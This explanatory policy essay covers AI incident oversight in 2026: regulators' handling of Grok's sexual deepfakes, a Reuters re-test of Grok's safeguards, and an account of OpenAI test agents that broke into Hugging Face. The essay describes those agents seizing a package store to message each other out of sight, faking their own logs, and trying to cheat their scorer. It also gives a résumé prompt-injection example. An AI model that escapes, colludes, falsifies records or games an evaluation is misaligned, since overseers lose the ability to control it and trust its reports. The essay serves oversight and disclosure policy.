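Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X in January 2026. It could fine X up to £18 million or a tenth of the company's global revenue, whichever is higher, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them.

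X acted before either decision. On 9 January it limited image requests on X to paying users, and the following week it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Publicity and the threat of fines had led to a correction within about three weeks.

Nine Reuters reporters then re-tested Grok. They gave it photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Because the subjects were consenting adults, the reporters could test the safeguards without harming anyone. They could not have tested the protection of children this way without legal risk.

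Official decisions took much longer. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). In October it was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation. On 3 December Vergnolle still described the Commission's investigation as a test of whether the Digital Services Act works.

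The EU also amended the AI Act, through the Digital Omnibus, to ban AI tools that undress people without their consent or make images of child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, too late to cover the images from January. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has to show that X handled a systemic risk badly, which involves a lot of judgement. The ban is a much clearer standard, and a tester can gather evidence of a violation by trying the tool.

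Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. The Grok case is stronger evidence for better enforcement. Outsiders had measured the problem by the end of January and regulators already had powers over X, so the delay was in the regulators' decision. A clearer rule should speed up that decision, but only if the regulator is willing to use it.

### How OpenAI missed its own warning

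In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills helped break into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to learn how to cheat on the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the most detailed outside account, shows that OpenAI had a warning. On 26 June agents gained full control of an internal store of software packages, which they were using to leave each other messages. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests, dealt with the flaw that had given the agents control and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were exchanging messages through the new copy.

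OpenAI had gone through the first four steps in three days. But closing one route did not stop the agents from communicating. A re-test for that behaviour might have shown this before the company launched tens of thousands of agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

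### Three investigators, six days and seven questions

OpenAI then invited in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues call their work, which had strict limits, the only external investigation of the attack.

| Limit | What the investigators could not do |
|---|---|
| Six days on site | Read most of the material themselves |
| Seven agreed questions | Judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes |
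| Events from 26 June to 13 July only | Examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| No queries to the main model | Test whether it would do something worse in other circumstances |
| No direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data | Search for evidence without asking for it |
| Redaction by OpenAI | Publish non-public facts, apart from the scope and terms of the work, against the company's wishes |

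The seven questions covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did and in what order, their reasoning, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last question. An unreleased model ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked access to this model, even for its own researchers, which is a sensible precaution but prevents anyone from reproducing the behaviour.

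The investigators still learned a lot, partly because they pushed for more data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents that had prepared the attack without taking part in it. On a later visit the investigators received 1,196 records chosen by a much simpler rule, which included any agent that had used the main message board. To check that the set was complete, they took 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

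The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first said the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents already had a way to work out the answers and mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would read their records and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Many agents also had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and METR thinks this pushed them towards cheating. A company that wanted to prevent a repeat would therefore need to fix its tests as well as its security.

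AI agents did much of the reading, which was the weakest part of the investigation. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5% of the attackers. The agents sometimes excused the behaviour they were reviewing, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

The redactions seem to have done less damage. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it, as it does for information about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so that version paraphrases some of the others.

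More worryingly, METR acknowledges in a footnote that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator who could return without an invitation would not have had to consider this.

The investigation therefore confirmed part of the incident, which was the second step. Nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for deciding what the company must change or for checking the changes. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, which METR had not seen beforehand or agreed to verify. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

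### Why California's law did not require a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

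1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

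The first three did not apply, because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that amendments narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

That leaves the fourth. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think the law's exclusion for certain tests arguably did not apply to OpenAI's, because the company had designed it to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of test is therefore too strong. They think the hardest condition to meet is the materially higher catastrophic risk, since this attack was far from causing mass injury. They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report.

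Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's August report strengthens the case for deception. Agents had researched how to fake or erase their own records, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small successful fakes. But the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is not "monitoring". The evidence also came too late to help. A 15-day deadline running from 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role, would have passed three weeks before METR published. Under SB 53, a company must know a great deal about an incident to tell whether it has to report it, and Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are meant to produce that knowledge.

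The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. A report has to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the emergency office will publish a yearly summary without company names. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way as California, so their laws have the same gap.

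Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed security. Companies could send a brief notice first and the details once they had dealt with the emergency. Regulators would also have the power to investigate. This seems right, because a short notice takes little effort and reports of near misses are the most useful, since there is still time to prevent the disaster.

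OpenAI, which disclosed its role voluntarily, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But Congress could stop the state from doing so. MLex (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would override state laws that put new incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The bill had not advanced by September.

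### A shared form for reporting flaws

Incident laws cover what companies must report about themselves, but an outside researcher who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell. Ordinary computer security has an established routine for this, called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the software maker privately, allows a fixed time for the repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. A public catalogue gives each known flaw its own number, so people can tell whether they are discussing the same one.

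Researchers have used this routine for AI too. In 2023 a team found that ChatGPT sometimes revealed pieces of its training data, including personal details, if a user asked it to repeat a single word forever. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later.

It often works less well for AI. Many AI flaws are tendencies and not clear-cut bugs, so a company may dispute that there is anything to repair. The same trick may also work on models from several companies, and a researcher who tells only one of them leaves the others exposed. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the safe harbour proposal, suggest three changes:

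1. Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct.
2. Companies would accept reports of all kinds of flaws, not just security bugs, and protect researchers who act in good faith.
3. A shared centre would pass each report to every organisation that the flaw might affect.

Suppose a researcher finds that a line of hidden text in a résumé raises a hiring tool's score. On the form, the researcher would name the tool and its version, give the exact text, and state how often it worked, say in 40 of 50 attempts. The researcher would also say who might be harmed and whether the trick was already public. The centre could send the report to the vendor, the laboratory that built the model, other vendors that use the same model and the agency that enforces employment law. At present the researcher would have to find all these organisations alone, and might not know which laboratory's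 model the vendor uses.

Only parts of this system exist. Some AI companies pay rewards for reports of certain flaws. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, which helps people study patterns but does not oblige anyone to respond. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about weaknesses and threats with one another. This helps the large developers, but the agreement doesn't include hospitals or small vendors.

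Bad reports could easily overwhelm a shared centre. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security flaws in January 2026 after receiving many worthless reports written with AI. A standard form would help if it required evidence that staff could quickly reproduce. The centre would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws, which criminals would want to steal, so it would need strong security and should delete what it no longer needs.

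### Who may an evaluator warn?

An evaluator working inside a company has signed an agreement about what it may publish. OpenAI's November agreements, for instance, let OpenAI ask for redactions. An evaluator who finds an urgent danger that the company refuses to fix would need to be able to warn somebody else.

In California, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the emergency office. Under SB 53, the office "may" review their reports but must review those from developers. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could also face a lawsuit for reporting an incident. Lawmakers could fix both problems by requiring the office to review reports from qualified evaluators and barring enforcement of contracts that forbid such reports.

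Employees have somewhat better protection. If staff work on the risk of critical safety incidents, SB 53 bars their company from punishing them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not include outside evaluators such as METR among these recipients, and this gap became important in the autumn.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

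Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what the three researchers had shared.

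Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three dismissed employees wrote that Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

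Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer. Companies need such rules. If any employee could decide alone what to share with outsiders, a company would have good reason to keep evaluators out. Nobody outside the company can say whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what permission they had.

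METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers to understand the attack and the data. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR may answer the next investigator's questions very carefully, whoever was right. A company that invites evaluators should tell staff in writing what they may discuss, and let someone outside their management decide doubtful cases quickly. OpenAI could also ask an independent person to review the three dismissals and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets involved.

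### How long should a finding stay secret?

The best argument for secrecy is that a description of an unrepaired flaw can show attackers how to exploit it. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown weakness in package software. Publishing the technical details before the software's users could install a repair would have put them at risk. Companies may also report more openly if they know their reports will not appear in a newspaper the next day. American aviation has benefited from confidential reporting since 1976, when NASA began collecting pilots' reports of mistakes and near misses and removing their names.

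But NASA publishes what it learns, and keeping the fault itself secret can leave people exposed. People went on buying Volkswagens during the sixteen months between the university's report on diesel cars and the EPA's public accusation. Anyone on X could already see how to make the images with Grok, so keeping quiet would have protected only X and its reputation. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to check or speak up.

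Early warnings can also mislead. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the attack steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motives did prove incomplete. If lawmakers had relied on it, they might have focused on hiding test answers, whereas METR's findings point to impossible tasks and agents that could communicate.

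A good compromise is to publish in two stages. Within days, the company or regulator should announce that an incident has happened, who may be at risk, what those people can do and which facts are still unconfirmed. Technical details can wait until users have a fix, with 90 days as the usual limit. If the company wants longer, someone outside it should decide, because companies have an interest in delay. A few details, such as instructions for making a weapon, should stay secret permanently, but the public can still be told that a model produced them and whether the developer has fixed the problem.
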